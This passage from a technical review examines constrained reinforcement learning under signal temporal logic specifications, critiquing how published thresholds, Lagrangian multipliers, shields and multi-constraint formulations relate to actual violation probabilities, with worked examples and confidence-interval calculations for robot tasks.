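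Without discounting, the total STL reward would be minus the number of violated windows. A threshold of −0.1 would then keep the expected number of violated windows at or below 0.1 and, by Markov's inequality, the violation probability at or below about 10 per cent, as with the earlier cap on violated windows. A threshold of −1 or lower would not limit the violation probability, since a policy could violate exactly one window in every run and still meet the threshold.

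The guarantee holds only if β is large. With β = 1, each satisfied window would subtract 0.37 from the score, so a patrol that satisfied all 901 windows would score −331. The guarantee also requires the count to start at the first complete window. Here the first window contains copies of the start state, which make the first few dozen windows count as violated whatever the robot does, so no policy could reach −0.1.

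Their actual settings are a discount of 0.99 and a threshold of −40. A robot that never satisfies a window scores about −100. One that completes its first pair of visits at step m and patrols perfectly from then on scores −100(1 − 0.99^m), which is −40 for m ≈ 51. At top speed, the robot needs about 30 steps to touch both regions from the middle of its starting area, plus time to turn. The threshold therefore mostly demands a quick start, and it has little to do with the formula's truth:

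| Behaviour | Formula | Score | Threshold of −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes both visits at step 99, then patrols perfectly | satisfied | −63 | missed |
| Completes both visits at step 40, stops patrolling at step 500 | violated | −33 | met |

Ikemoto and Ushio accurately describe the threshold as a hyperparameter and say that a higher value makes the agent more conservative, but an engineer can't work out a violation rate from that description.

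Their second task is F[0,450](G[0,49] region 1 or G[0,49] region 2), which requires the robot to reach one of the regions and stay there for 50 samples. Here they rescale the reward so that a satisfied window earns 1 and a violated one almost 0, and they set the threshold at 35. A robot that arrives at step 20 and never leaves scores about 49. If it does that in 71 per cent of runs and never arrives in the others, it averages 35, so it can meet the threshold while violating the formula in 29 per cent of runs. A robot that stays for exactly 50 samples and then leaves satisfies the formula but earns less than 1.

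Dropping the discount doesn't help much with an outer F. The formula has 451 windows, so a threshold of l would guarantee a satisfaction probability of only l/451. Guaranteeing a probability of 90 per cent would take a threshold of 406, so the robot would have to spend nearly the whole run in the region.

For a formula whose outer operator is G, the earlier fix of assigning a cost only to the first violated window makes the undiscounted expected cost equal the violation probability. Because the episode must now continue after a violation so that the agent can collect task reward, the agent's state needs one extra bit to record whether a violation has already occurred.

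*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) limits the average cost of the worst runs instead of the average over all runs. This can help when the cost counts violated windows, because the average over all runs may be low even if a few runs violate many windows. It adds nothing if each violating run costs 1. With a violation rate of 5 per cent, for example, the worst tenth of runs then has an average cost of 0.5, which is just ten times the violation rate.

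### Learning the formula first

A constraint can guide the agent only if the agent sometimes comes close to meeting it. Ikemoto and Ushio's task reward penalises large control inputs and leaving the working area, so an agent that hasn't yet discovered the regions does well by hardly moving. To address this, they update the actor using only the STL critic for the first 300,000 of the 600,000 steps, while also training the task critic. In the second phase, they add the task reward and the multiplier.

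They compared this with 600,000 steps of constrained training from the start, using SAC and ten random seeds. On the patrol task, the agent without pre-training took a long time to get near the threshold. Meanwhile, the multiplier grew large, and the task reward fell because the agent was in effect learning only the formula. The pre-trained agent got near the threshold fairly quickly and then improved its task reward. On the staying task, the pre-trained agent came close to 35, while the agent without pre-training stayed far below it.

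Ikemoto and Ushio attribute the benefit to the satisfying experiences that the first phase stores for later training. That can only be part of the explanation, because the memory holds 100,000 steps and contains nothing from the first phase once the second has run that long. After that, the agent depends on a policy that already produces satisfying trajectories.

In both tasks, the success rates, measured on 100 trajectories at each evaluation, rose along with the STL reward. The paper reports these rates only as curves, so they can't be compared exactly with the violation rates that Kalagarla and colleagues report.

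The same problem arises with LTL. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) report in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* that agents often ignore the constraint entirely, because the task reward arrives early and the constraint's reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct steps. Their method gives the agent partial credit for progress through the formula's automaton.

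Shah and colleagues also use a fixed multiplier. It is enough because they want the highest task reward among the policies that best satisfy the formula, which doesn't require mixing policies to meet an intermediate threshold. They prove that any multiplier above (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)) works, where R_max and R_min bound the task reward and ε is the gap in constraint value between the best policies and all others. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 10,000. The gap is usually unknown, so in practice they tune the multiplier.

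Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly change how the constraint reaches the learning algorithm:

- *ILCL* (2025) spreads the violation of a whole trajectory over its individual states, so that a standard Lagrangian method can use it.
- *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) splits a specification into things that must never happen, which become the constraint, and things that must happen, which become subgoals. It uses the real-valued predicates of STL.
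- *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up several costs with fixed weights and caps the multiplier, much as Kalagarla and colleagues do with B.

With fixed weights, the threshold applies to the weighted sum of the costs, so a low cost on one requirement can offset a high cost on another.

### Critics that overestimate

Ikemoto and Ushio also compared three algorithms on the patrol. DDPG stayed well below the threshold, while SAC and TD3, a modified version of DDPG, got above it. SAC and TD3 both train two copies of each critic and use the lower prediction. TD3 differs from DDPG in other ways too, so a test in which they removed only the second copy from SAC shows the effect of that copy more clearly. That agent came near the threshold during pre-training, then got worse at satisfying the formula once the task reward was added.

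The actor is trained to choose actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to choose ones that the critic overrates. Constrained training probably makes this worse because the multiplier κ depends on the STL critic's predictions rather than on measured results. If that critic overestimates how well the robot satisfies the formula, κ can fall while the robot is violating it.

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in a constrained version of SAC, on tasks without temporal logic. The predicted cost fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the agent's return collapsed. Setting a floor of 0 on the predictions prevented this. The program also updated the multiplier from the cost measured in each episode. Both measures would be easy to apply to STL. On the patrol, for example, predictions could be kept between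 −100 and 0, because the true STL value always lies in that range.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the paired cost critics but replaces the single multiplier with a network that outputs one for each state. This suits requirements that must hold from every state, whereas a constraint on the satisfaction probability measured from the start of a run needs only one multiplier.

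### Limiting violations during training

The methods so far constrain only the final policy, so the agent may violate the formula any number of times while it learns. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not with a real drone that is stranded whenever it misses a recharge.

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) requires every training episode, including the first, to satisfy a formula with at least a set probability. It uses time window temporal logic, which is related to STL and whose formulas translate into finite automata. The engineer must know which outcomes each action can have and which of them occurs with probability at least 1 − ε.

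Suppose the robot is d moves from completing the task and has k steps left. Each slip uses up two steps, the lost one and another to undo it, so the robot can still finish after (k − d)/2 slips, rounded down. The probability of slipping no more often than that is a lower bound on its chance of success if it heads straight for completion. With d = 8, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, it can slip once and the bound is 0.736. The program allows an exploratory action only if the bound would stay at or above the required probability even after the action's worst outcome. Otherwise the robot heads for completion.

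The proof that every episode meets the requirement has a gap, because the robot may explore again whenever lucky moves restore its slack. In one example, the same robot has a required probability of 0.7, and every slip sets it back one move. If its first six moves succeed, it is two moves away with four steps left. The rule then lets it step in the wrong direction, after which it needs three successful moves in a row, which has probability 0.729. A robot that steps the wrong way whenever the rule allows completes the task in only 62 per cent of episodes.

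In the experiment, the bound was cautious enough that this did not matter. A simulated drone on an 8×8 grid had to pick up a parcel, deliver it and return to base within time limits, while collecting as much monitoring reward as possible. With a requirement of 0.7, it satisfied the constraint in 85.3 per cent of 400,000 training episodes. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward only for completing the delivery reached 35.8 per cent, even though it had no other objective.

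Overriding an agent's actions can also work much better than penalizing it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares the two methods on control tasks with a safety condition instead of an STL formula. Overriding gave no hard violations, by construction. A Lagrangian agent with a budget of 0.01 had hard violation rates of 8 per cent on a pendulum and 35 per cent on a quadrotor, which rose to 43 and 59 per cent by the end of training. The pendulum figure varied greatly between seeds.

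Two papers bring STL into the control loop. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) adds a robustness monitor to an agent trained with PPO and combines it with conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error margins on predictions. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) return to the strictest version of the constraint and try to satisfy the formula in every training episode.

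The program tracks the robot's spare time, which is the time left before a deadline minus the worst-case travel time. Suppose a mobile charger is 30 metres away and can move away at 0.2 metres per step, with 60 steps left. The worst-case distance is 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 metres. A robot that can always cover 1 metre per step needs at most 42 steps, which leaves 18 to spare. At every step, the program makes the smallest correction to the agent's action that keeps the spare time from running out. With several targets, it first finds an order of visits that meets all the deadlines and then tracks the tightest one. The task reward has no STL term.

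The experiments tested two formulas with SAC in episodes of 300 steps. The first required a visit to either of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and the robot satisfied it in 99.56 per cent of training episodes. The second required regular recharging and visits to two randomly moving targets, with a 10-step stay at each, and the robot satisfied it in 95.2 per cent of training episodes. The agents earned less task reward than one trained without a formula because they had to keep leaving the rewarding area.

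Most failures were late arrivals. If the robot can't move fast enough to keep its spare time, the program relaxes the condition by an amount ε, which allows a delay. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the delay is at most ε divided by a constant. But the program sets ε during the run, with no upper limit, so an engineer can't use the theorem to work out beforehand how late the robot might be.

The method also assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that its top speed and a limit on disturbances are known, so it is model-free only with respect to the reward. The wheeled robot of Ikemoto and Ushio has to turn before driving in a new direction, so its worst-case travel time would have to include turning. Yüksel and colleagues suggest this extension but don't work it out.

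## Several temporal constraints at once

A delivery robot usually has more than one rule to follow. Suppose it must always drive slower than 3 metres per second (φ₁), always stay more than 0.5 metres from people (φ₂), and visit a charger in every 15-minute window (φ₃). Let J(π) be the expected number of deliveries under policy π, and let ρᵢ be the robustness of φᵢ over a run. An engineer can turn this into an optimisation problem in three ways:

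| Formulation | Problem |
|---|---|
| Conjunction | maximise J(π) subject to P(φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃) ≥ p |
| Weighted sum | maximise J(π) + w₁E[ρ₁] + w₂E[ρ₂] + w₃E[ρ₃] |
| Separate thresholds | maximise J(π) subject to P(not φᵢ) ≤ dᵢ for each i |

The conjunction of the constraints is a single formula, so the methods of the previous section apply to it if it fits their restricted syntax. It causes the most trouble in the methods that also use its robustness as a reward.

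### What a conjunction hides

Suppose the smallest margins in a run are 2 metres per second for speed and 0.1 metres for distance. The robustness of the conjunction is then 0.1, the smaller number. An engineer who sees only that number can't tell which requirement came close to failing, or that the robot stayed well below its speed limit.

The comparison also depends on units. With distance in centimetres, the margins are 2 and 10, so the robustness is now the speed margin, 2. Changing the units doesn't change the sign, but it may change what the agent learns first. If the robot breaks the speed limit by 0.5 metres per second and comes 0.2 metres too close to someone, the robustness is −0.5, and only slowing down improves it. With distance in centimetres, the robustness is −20, and the robot can improve it only by keeping a greater distance.

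The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a scale, such as the limit itself. The margins of 2 and 0.1 then become 0.67 and 0.2. The engineer must still decide how much speed is worth how much distance, because no formula can determine that. Varnai and Dimarogonas's alternative rule for "and" doesn't determine it either. Their rule is scale-invariant only when every margin changes by the same factor. Like the minimum, it gives about 0.1 for margins of 2 and 0.1, and about 2 for margins of 2 and 10.

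*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that every logic that defines "and" with a minimum or maximum hides partial progress in this way. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that if the minimum is replaced with a rule that gives credit for raising any one of several equal margins, the result for three or more constraints must depend on how the engineer groups them. For example, the average of 1, 1 and 4 is 2, but averaging 1 and 4 first and then averaging the result with the other 1 gives 1.75.

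A cost that counts only whether the conjunction failed avoids the problem with units, but it doesn't show which part failed. In Ikemoto and Ushio's patrol task, a window that misses region 1 gets the same reward of about −1 as a window that misses both regions. Even if the agent trains on the conjunction, the program can run a separate monitor for each part and log the results with almost no extra computation.

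### Surpluses that pay for violations

A weighted sum uses every margin, but it lets a surplus in one cancel a shortfall in another. With both weights at 1, a run with margins of 2 for speed and −0.5 for distance scores 1.5, while a run with margins of 0.4 and 0.1 satisfies both requirements but scores only 0.5. Counting only the negative margins removes this problem, since the scores become −0.5 and 0. However, the agent can still accept violations to make more deliveries.

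When several reward machines run in parallel, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give the agent a weighted sum of the machines' rewards at every step, using fixed weights.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition that one policy dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and at least as good on all the others. If all the weights are positive, no policy dominates the one with the highest weighted sum, because a dominating policy would have a higher sum. But an undominated policy can still violate one of the formulas in every run.

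Finding suitable weights gets harder quickly as constraints are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on a navigation task without temporal logic. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time. Harder versions also required it to stay out of lava, and then to avoid running out of energy, 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each constraint, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination:

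| Constraints | Training runs | Runs that met the constraints and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | many |
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 343 | 0 |

Each run took 3 million steps, so the search with three constraints used about a billion steps without finding a good setting. Each combination had only one run, so a few of the failures may have been due to chance, and a finer grid might have contained a good setting. The trend is still a strong argument against setting the weights by hand.

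### From separate thresholds to a joint guarantee

Separate thresholds limit how often each formula may fail, but the engineer may also want to know how often all of them hold in the same run. Suppose each of the three formulas holds with probability 0.95. The answer then depends on how the failures overlap:

| Overlap of failures | Probability that all three formulas hold |
|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 0.85 |
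| Independent | 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 |
| Always in the same runs | 0.95 |

By the union bound, the probability that at least one formula fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, here 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. Without knowing how much the failures overlap, the engineer can rely only on a probability of 0.85 that all three formulas hold.

To guarantee that all three formulas hold together with probability at least 0.95, their failure probabilities must therefore add up to at most 0.05. Equal division gives 0.0167 each, so each formula must hold with probability about 0.983. Assuming independence hardly changes this, since the cube root of 0.95 is also about 0.983. The division can also be unequal. If crowds make the distance rule hard to keep, the engineer could allow it a failure probability of 0.03 and the other two 0.01 each.

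For a fixed joint target, each formula's allowed failure rate shrinks as formulas are added. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, cite a figure of more than 200 requirements for realistic autonomous driving. With 200 formulas and a joint target of 0.95, dividing the allowed failure probability equally lets each formula fail in 0.025 per cent of runs. Confirming that rate for a single formula at 95 per cent confidence would take about 12,000 test runs without a failure, compared with about 180 when there are three formulas.

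Dividing the budget can also rule out good policies. If a wet floor makes all three formulas fail in the same 4 per cent of runs, the robot meets the joint target of 0.95 but misses all three thresholds of 0.983. This policy would satisfy a single threshold of 0.95 on the conjunction. That threshold would also ensure that each formula holds with probability at least 0.95, because the conjunction fails whenever one of its parts does. But it would allow the robot to violate the distance rule in as many as 5 per cent of runs, so the engineer may want to add a stricter limit for that rule.

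The cost can instead be the number of formulas violated in a run, with its expected value constrained to at most 0.05. By the union bound, the probability of violating any formula is then also at most 0.05, and the agent learns the best way to divide the 0.05 among the formulas. The individual costs can be added safely because each counts a violation once per run and all have equal weight.

Some published costs look like violation probabilities but aren't. Roy, Girgis and colleagues limit the share of time steps at which a specified event occurs. Over runs of 1,000 steps, a limit of 1 per cent allows ten such steps in every run. Berducci and Grosu use a binary cost for each safety requirement and end the episode at a violation. Without discounting, each expected cost would be a violation probability, but their discount makes late failures count for less. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.05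 would allow failures at step 100 in nearly 14 per cent of runs. Because the episode ends at the first violation, two requirements can both fail only if they fail at the same step. The failures therefore hardly overlap, which makes the pessimistic figure of 0.85 the realistic one.

### One multiplier for each constraint

The Lagrangian method needs one multiplier λₖ for each constraint. With Cₖ as the expected cost of constraint k and dₖ as its threshold, the agent and the multipliers play the same game as before over

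L = J − λ₁(C₁ − d₁) − … − λ_K(C_K − d_K)

After each round, the program changes every multiplier separately:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − dₖ))

Suppose η is 10 and all three multipliers are at 4:

| Constraint | Violation rate | Threshold | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Distance | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4.3 |
| Charging | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.5 |

Between updates, the agent has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as it does with a single constraint.

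Kalagarla and colleagues treat only one constraint and call the extension to several straightforward. Mathematically it is, because every expected cost is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. K constraints therefore add K linear conditions. If some policy meets all the thresholds, there is an optimal policy that mixes at most K + 1 deterministic policies.

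Keeping track of several constraints is also simple. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs one automaton per objective in parallel and records in a vector which ones accepted. Its formulas have no time bounds, but flags could do the same job for STL. This also avoids a limit of the restricted syntax, in which a whole specification must begin with a single F or G, because an "always" requirement and an "eventually" requirement can each have their own final flag.

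Splitting the patrolling formula into "keep visiting A" and "keep visiting B" enlarges the state because it replaces one final flag with two. Both flags are blank until the first window is complete, so together they have five possible values instead of three, and the number of states on the 16-cell grid rises from 768 to 1,280. The split may also change the agent's behaviour. With one conjunction, the lowest-cost policy stops patrolling after any failed window, whereas with separate thresholds a robot that has failed to visit A in time still has a reason to keep visiting B.

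Learning is harder for reasons that the linear conditions don't capture. Every multiplier changes the reward that the agent is trying to learn, and noise in any one violation estimate disturbs the whole policy. Roy, Girgis and colleagues point out that when the agent takes a long time to discover a required behaviour, its multiplier can grow very large and destabilise training. They therefore keep the total weight fixed:

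λₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(a₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The program adjusts the numbers zₖ, a₀ is a constant, and the task reward gets the remaining weight. With three constraints, and with a₀ and every zₖ at 0, the task and each constraint have a weight of 0.25. If the zₖ of one unmet constraint rises to 5, that constraint's weight becomes 0.98 and the task's falls below 0.01. The updates stay bounded, but the agent learns almost nothing about its task until it meets that constraint.

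They add a "bootstrap constraint", which requires a minimum level of success on the main task. The task can then gain weight in the same way as the other requirements. The delivery robot, for example, could be required to complete at least one delivery in 80 per cent of runs.

### When no policy meets every threshold

Kalagarla and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies the constraints, which becomes less likely to hold with each added formula. Suppose the robot must also make one delivery to a house nine minutes from the only charger. Each formula is easy to satisfy on its own, but the round trip takes 18 minutes, so any run that includes the delivery violates the 15-minute charging rule.

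With a threshold of 0.05 for each formula, the Lagrangian method's multipliers never converge. Every run violates at least one formula, so the two violation rates add up to at least 1, while the thresholds add up to 0.1. The sum of the two multipliers therefore rises by at least 0.9η in every round. With η = 0.1, it is at least 90 after 1,000 rounds, and the task reward has almost no influence on the policy. Rising multipliers don't prove that the constraints conflict, because multipliers also rise when a policy that meets both thresholds exists but the agent hasn't found it.

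Loose thresholds can hide the conflict. If each formula may fail in half of the runs, the robot can toss a coin before each run to decide whether to make the delivery or stay near the charger. It then meets both thresholds without ever satisfying both formulas in the same run.

The engineer can relax a deadline. Extending the charging interval to 20 minutes makes the trip possible with two minutes to spare. This is usually the best repair if the original 15 minutes was a cautious guess, but not if the battery lasts only 15 minutes.

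The program can also relax the thresholds automatically by letting each violation rate exceed its threshold by sᵢ and subtracting a penalty Mᵢsᵢ from the objective. In the Lagrangian method, this is equivalent to capping multiplier i at Mᵢ. With caps of 50 for charging and 10 for delivery, the robot would give up the delivery constraint unless the reward it earns from deliveries outweighs the difference in penalties.

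Strict priorities require no penalty weights. The program first finds the lowest possible violation rate for the most important formula. It then minimises the violation rate of the next formula without letting the first rate rise by more than a small tolerance, and optimises the task reward last. If charging comes first in the example, the robot never goes to the house. Without the tolerance, the robot would give up any number of deliveries to avoid one extra charging failure in a million runs.

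Berducci and Grosu combine priorities with separate costs. In their example, a cart balancing a pole must pass a hanging obstacle to reach a target. An upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to tilt it and risk dropping it. They rank safety first (don't drop the pole, hit the obstacle or leave the track), then reaching the target, then comfort (keep the pole nearly upright as often as possible). Each safety requirement has its own cost and threshold. The reward comes from the target requirement, and a run never counts as a failure for lack of comfort.

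The added training reward comes from *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), which infers priorities from the requirements' classes and evaluates the requirements in that order. The specification language resembles a simple part of STL, with "always", "eventually" and "eventually always" applied to plain conditions, and the only deadline is the end of the episode.

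### Constraints that change as the agent makes progress

There is little evidence on using several STL constraints at once. Ikemoto and Ushio and Yüksel and colleagues both trained on a conjunction, and the latter reported how often the robot satisfied the whole formula. Hamilton found that a conjunction did better than a weighted sum on the cart-pole. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested their driving agent on 100 episodes after every 100,000 training steps and plotted satisfaction for each formula separately, but they set no thresholds. No published study appears to train an agent on two or more STL formulas with a threshold for each and report the separate violation rates, although a small search could have missed one.

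The most detailed related case is *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, which Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi presented at NeurIPS 2025. It uses STL's real-valued predicates, but its test formulas have no deadlines and are in effect linear temporal logic. Its distinctive feature is a safety constraint that can change when the agent reaches a goal. In one test task, the agent must avoid an obstacle region until it reaches goal 1, then go to goal 2 by any route.

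The method works as follows:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton.
2. For each automaton state, it finds the transitions after which success is impossible. The safety condition for that state is that none of them occurs.
3. The remaining transitions show which goals the agent should pursue next.
4. The agent observes the system state, the automaton state and the current goals. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in an accepting state.
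5. One network predicts future reward and another predicts the lowest future safety margin. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted margin is above 0.

In the example, the agent must stay outside the obstacle until it reaches goal 1, and no safety condition applies after that. If several safety conditions apply at the same stage, the program joins them with "and" and uses the minimum of their margins. The method therefore keeps safety separate from the task reward, but it can't give each safety condition its own threshold.

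The safety network learns from the target

γ_c min(c, Q′) + (1 − γ_c) c

where c is the current margin and Q′ is the network's prediction for the next state. The number γ_c rises towards 1 during training, so the network looks further and further ahead.

This target can overestimate safety when movement is noisy. Suppose the current margin is 0.2 and the next is 1, after which the robot stays permanently at a margin of 1 with probability 0.6 or −1 with probability 0.4. The next state's value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the current state's value is min(0.2, 0.2) = 0.2, and the action passes the test. But the true expected minimum is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.28, and the robot violates the condition in 40 per cent of runs. Like the 2015 batch Q-learning rule, the target averages too early. The stated convergence to the expected minimum therefore can't hold in general, though there is no error when the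 movement and the policy are deterministic. Even a correct expected minimum above 0 would allow violations, since good runs can offset bad ones.

Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with 5 million training steps and five seeds for each task. They compared it with a reward machine that ends the episode at a violation, and with the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step. The table gives the range of success rates over the three robots:

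| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, then goal 2 | 83.8–100% | 91.2–98.8% | 0–1.2% |
| Both goals in any order | 92.5–98.8% | 76.2–100% | 0–61.3% |
| Goal 1, always avoiding the obstacle | 85–100% | 0–15% | 2.5–3.8% |
| Avoid the obstacle until goal 1, then goal 2 | 60–97.5% | 0% | 0–2.5% |
| Repeat both goals, always avoiding the obstacle | 62.5–82.5% | 0% | 0% |

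The Logical Options Framework is the more informative baseline. It does about as well as the new method without an obstacle but almost always fails with one, probably because of its fixed penalty. The reward machine usually fails even without an obstacle, so we can learn little about safety from its results. The lowest success rate in the fourth row, 60 per cent for the point robot, has a standard deviation of 54.8 points. This fits three seeds that always succeeded and two that always failed, so an engineer using this method should train several policies and test each one.

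Two ablations show which parts matter. The method uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a place the agent reached by accident as if it had been the goal. Without it, average success over the four tasks that don't repeat fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent. Replacing the minimum margin with a discounted sum of violation costs lowered success on the safety tasks from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of four cost limits. (The main results average 87.5 per cent on what should be the same tasks, so the 75.4 may come from different runs. The gap is large either way.)

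The second ablation is a reason to be cautious about summing costs, but it doesn't show that separate Lagrangian constraints would fail, because the modified agent still filtered its actions with a fixed limit and had no multipliers to adjust. The success rates also combine two kinds of failure, entering the obstacle and missing a goal, so they don't show how often the agent violated the safety condition.

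Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm to reach three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, and they then used it on a real arm. Sixteen successes leave considerable doubt about its reliability, since a policy that fails in 17 per cent of runs would still succeed in all 16 about one time in twenty.

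## What the experiments show about sample efficiency and violations

Sample efficiency is the amount of interaction an agent needs to reach a stated performance, such as satisfying the formula in 90 per cent of runs. Papers on STL measure that interaction in episodes, environment steps or computing time, and the choice can change which agent appears more sample-efficient. Aksaray and colleagues trained their 2016 patrolling agent for 2,000 episodes of at most 14 moves, or at most 28,000 steps. Ikemoto and Ushio trained their wheeled robot for 600,000 steps in episodes of 1,000 steps, or 600 episodes. The robot therefore used less than a third as many episodes but at least 21 times as many steps.

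Steps are usually the better measure of sample efficiency, since each one gives the agent something to learn from. Episodes matter more when restarting takes a lot of work, for example when someone has to carry the robot back to its starting point.

Computing time is the least informative measure of the learning method because it depends so much on the implementation. The 2016 program took about 0.18 seconds per episode with 676 possible histories, while the τ-MDP program of Venkataraman and colleagues took about 0.13 seconds with 1,936, on a processor with a lower clock speed.

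Even a step count can leave out much of an agent's interaction with the environment. On the patrolling task, Kalagarla and colleagues use 5,000 evaluation runs in each round. These take about 80,000 steps, nearly three times the 2016 agent's entire training budget. Failed tuning runs also use steps, which papers rarely count.

Training for more episodes doesn't always produce more learning, either. The 2020 agent trained for five times as many episodes as the 2016 agent, but it learned almost nothing in the extra 8,000 because the learning rate both agents used shrinks so fast.

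### Four violation rates

A violation rate can describe the agent during training or the finished policy, and it can be a fraction of trajectories or of time steps, which gives four different rates. The training rate matters for a real robot because a crash in episode 50 does as much damage as a crash after deployment. Engineers use the finished policy's rate to decide whether to deploy it.

For a plain "always" condition, such as a speed limit, the program can check every time step, but the share of steps that violate the condition doesn't determine the share of runs that violate the formula. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps and the robot speeds in 0.1 per cent of all steps. It could be speeding for one step in every run, in which case every run violates the formula, or throughout one run in a thousand, in which case only 0.1 per cent of runs do.

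A robot may miss a deadline without doing anything wrong at a particular step, so the program has to count windows instead. Under the charging requirement G[0,105] F[0,15], suppose a drone takes 20 minutes to return to the charger once and is otherwise on time. Four of the 106 windows, or 3.8 per cent, then contain no visit to the charger, and the whole trajectory violates the formula.

### How much a test can establish

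A satisfaction rate from test trajectories is an estimate. If a policy satisfies the formula in a share p of n independent runs, the 95 per cent margin is approximately

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Result | Test trajectories | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 patrol, robustness reward: 0.936 | 500 | 0.915 to 0.957 |
| 2016 patrol, probability reward: 0.732 | 500 | 0.693 to 0.771 |
| 2021 patrol, at least 0.7 required: 0.702 | 10,000 | 0.693 to 0.711 |

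The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. Venkataraman and colleagues' reaching policy failed in 2 of 500 trajectories, for which the formula gives a violation rate between −0.2 and 0.95 per cent. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.05 to 1.4 per cent, so the true rate could be more than three times the observed 0.4 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if none of n runs fail, the violation rate is probably below about 3/n. The 2016 reaching policy trained for robustness succeeded in all 1,000 test runs, so its violation rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

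These intervals describe one trained policy. Another training run with the same settings may produce a better or worse one. If σ is the standard deviation of the true satisfaction rate between training runs, and the engineer trains m policies and tests each one n times, the standard error of the average is

√(σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn))

Suppose the probability of satisfying the specification averages p = 0.936 across training runs, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.05. Testing one policy 500 times then gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.10 for the method, compared with 0.02 if variation between runs is ignored. Raising the number of tests to 10,000 hardly changes the margin, but spreading the original 500 tests over five separately trained policies cuts it to about 0.05. In practice σ has to be estimated from the same few runs, which makes the margin wider still.

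The 2016 paper has only one policy per reward, which is not enough to estimate σ, and Venkataraman and colleagues show the spread of their 75 training runs only as a histogram. The variation can be extreme. For the point robot of Manganaris and colleagues, three policies apparently always succeeded and two always failed. Training only one of those policies and testing it 500 times would have given a success rate of either 100 per cent or 0 per cent, with a tiny margin of error.

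The scores also reflect an advantage for the baselines, because Meng and colleagues allowed each baseline ten attempts and their own method one. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a policy that succeeds in 17 per cent of single attempts succeeds at least once in ten with probability 0.84, which is about the score of their best baseline on the point robot. Starting states differ in difficulty, so that baseline's true single-attempt rate could be quite different from 17 per cent, but the published score is not a single-attempt rate.

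### The studies side by side

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) replaces trial and error on the task with a learned model of the system's motion. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) aims to keep a robot safe throughout training, using LTL instead of STL.

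| Study and task | Agent's state | Training budget | Baseline | Satisfaction by the finished policy | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aksaray and colleagues: patrol, 16 cells, robustness reward | 676 histories | 2,000 episodes | probability reward | 0.936 (baseline 0.732) | not reported |
| Venkataraman and colleagues: same formula, 36 cells | 324 states | 10,000 episodes | τ-MDP | 0.679 (baseline plotted only) | not reported |
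| Kalagarla and colleagues: same formula, 16 cells, at least 0.7 required | 768 states | not reported | optimal cost from a linear program | 0.702 | not reported |
| Ikemoto and Ushio: 1,000-step patrol | 5 numbers | 600,000 steps | no flags; other algorithms | plotted only | not reported |
| Bozkurt and colleagues: two targets in turn, five simulators | continuous state plus up to 50 clock entries | 400,000 steps | recent history or recurrent network | plotted only | no total given |
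| Kapoor and colleagues: five control tasks | 2 to 16 numbers | 400 to 2,000 random trajectories | none | 100% on the robot arm; mostly robustness elsewhere | not reported |
| Cai and Vasile: Mars rover, ten sites in order | continuous state plus task stage | 20,000 episodes of up to 5,000 steps | no safety filter | plotted only | plotted only |

Hardly any of these rows can be compared directly, because even tasks that look alike differ. The 2016 version of the reaching task required a single visit to the corner, while the 2020 and 2021 versions required two consecutive samples there. The 2021 robot also started one cell further from the corner.

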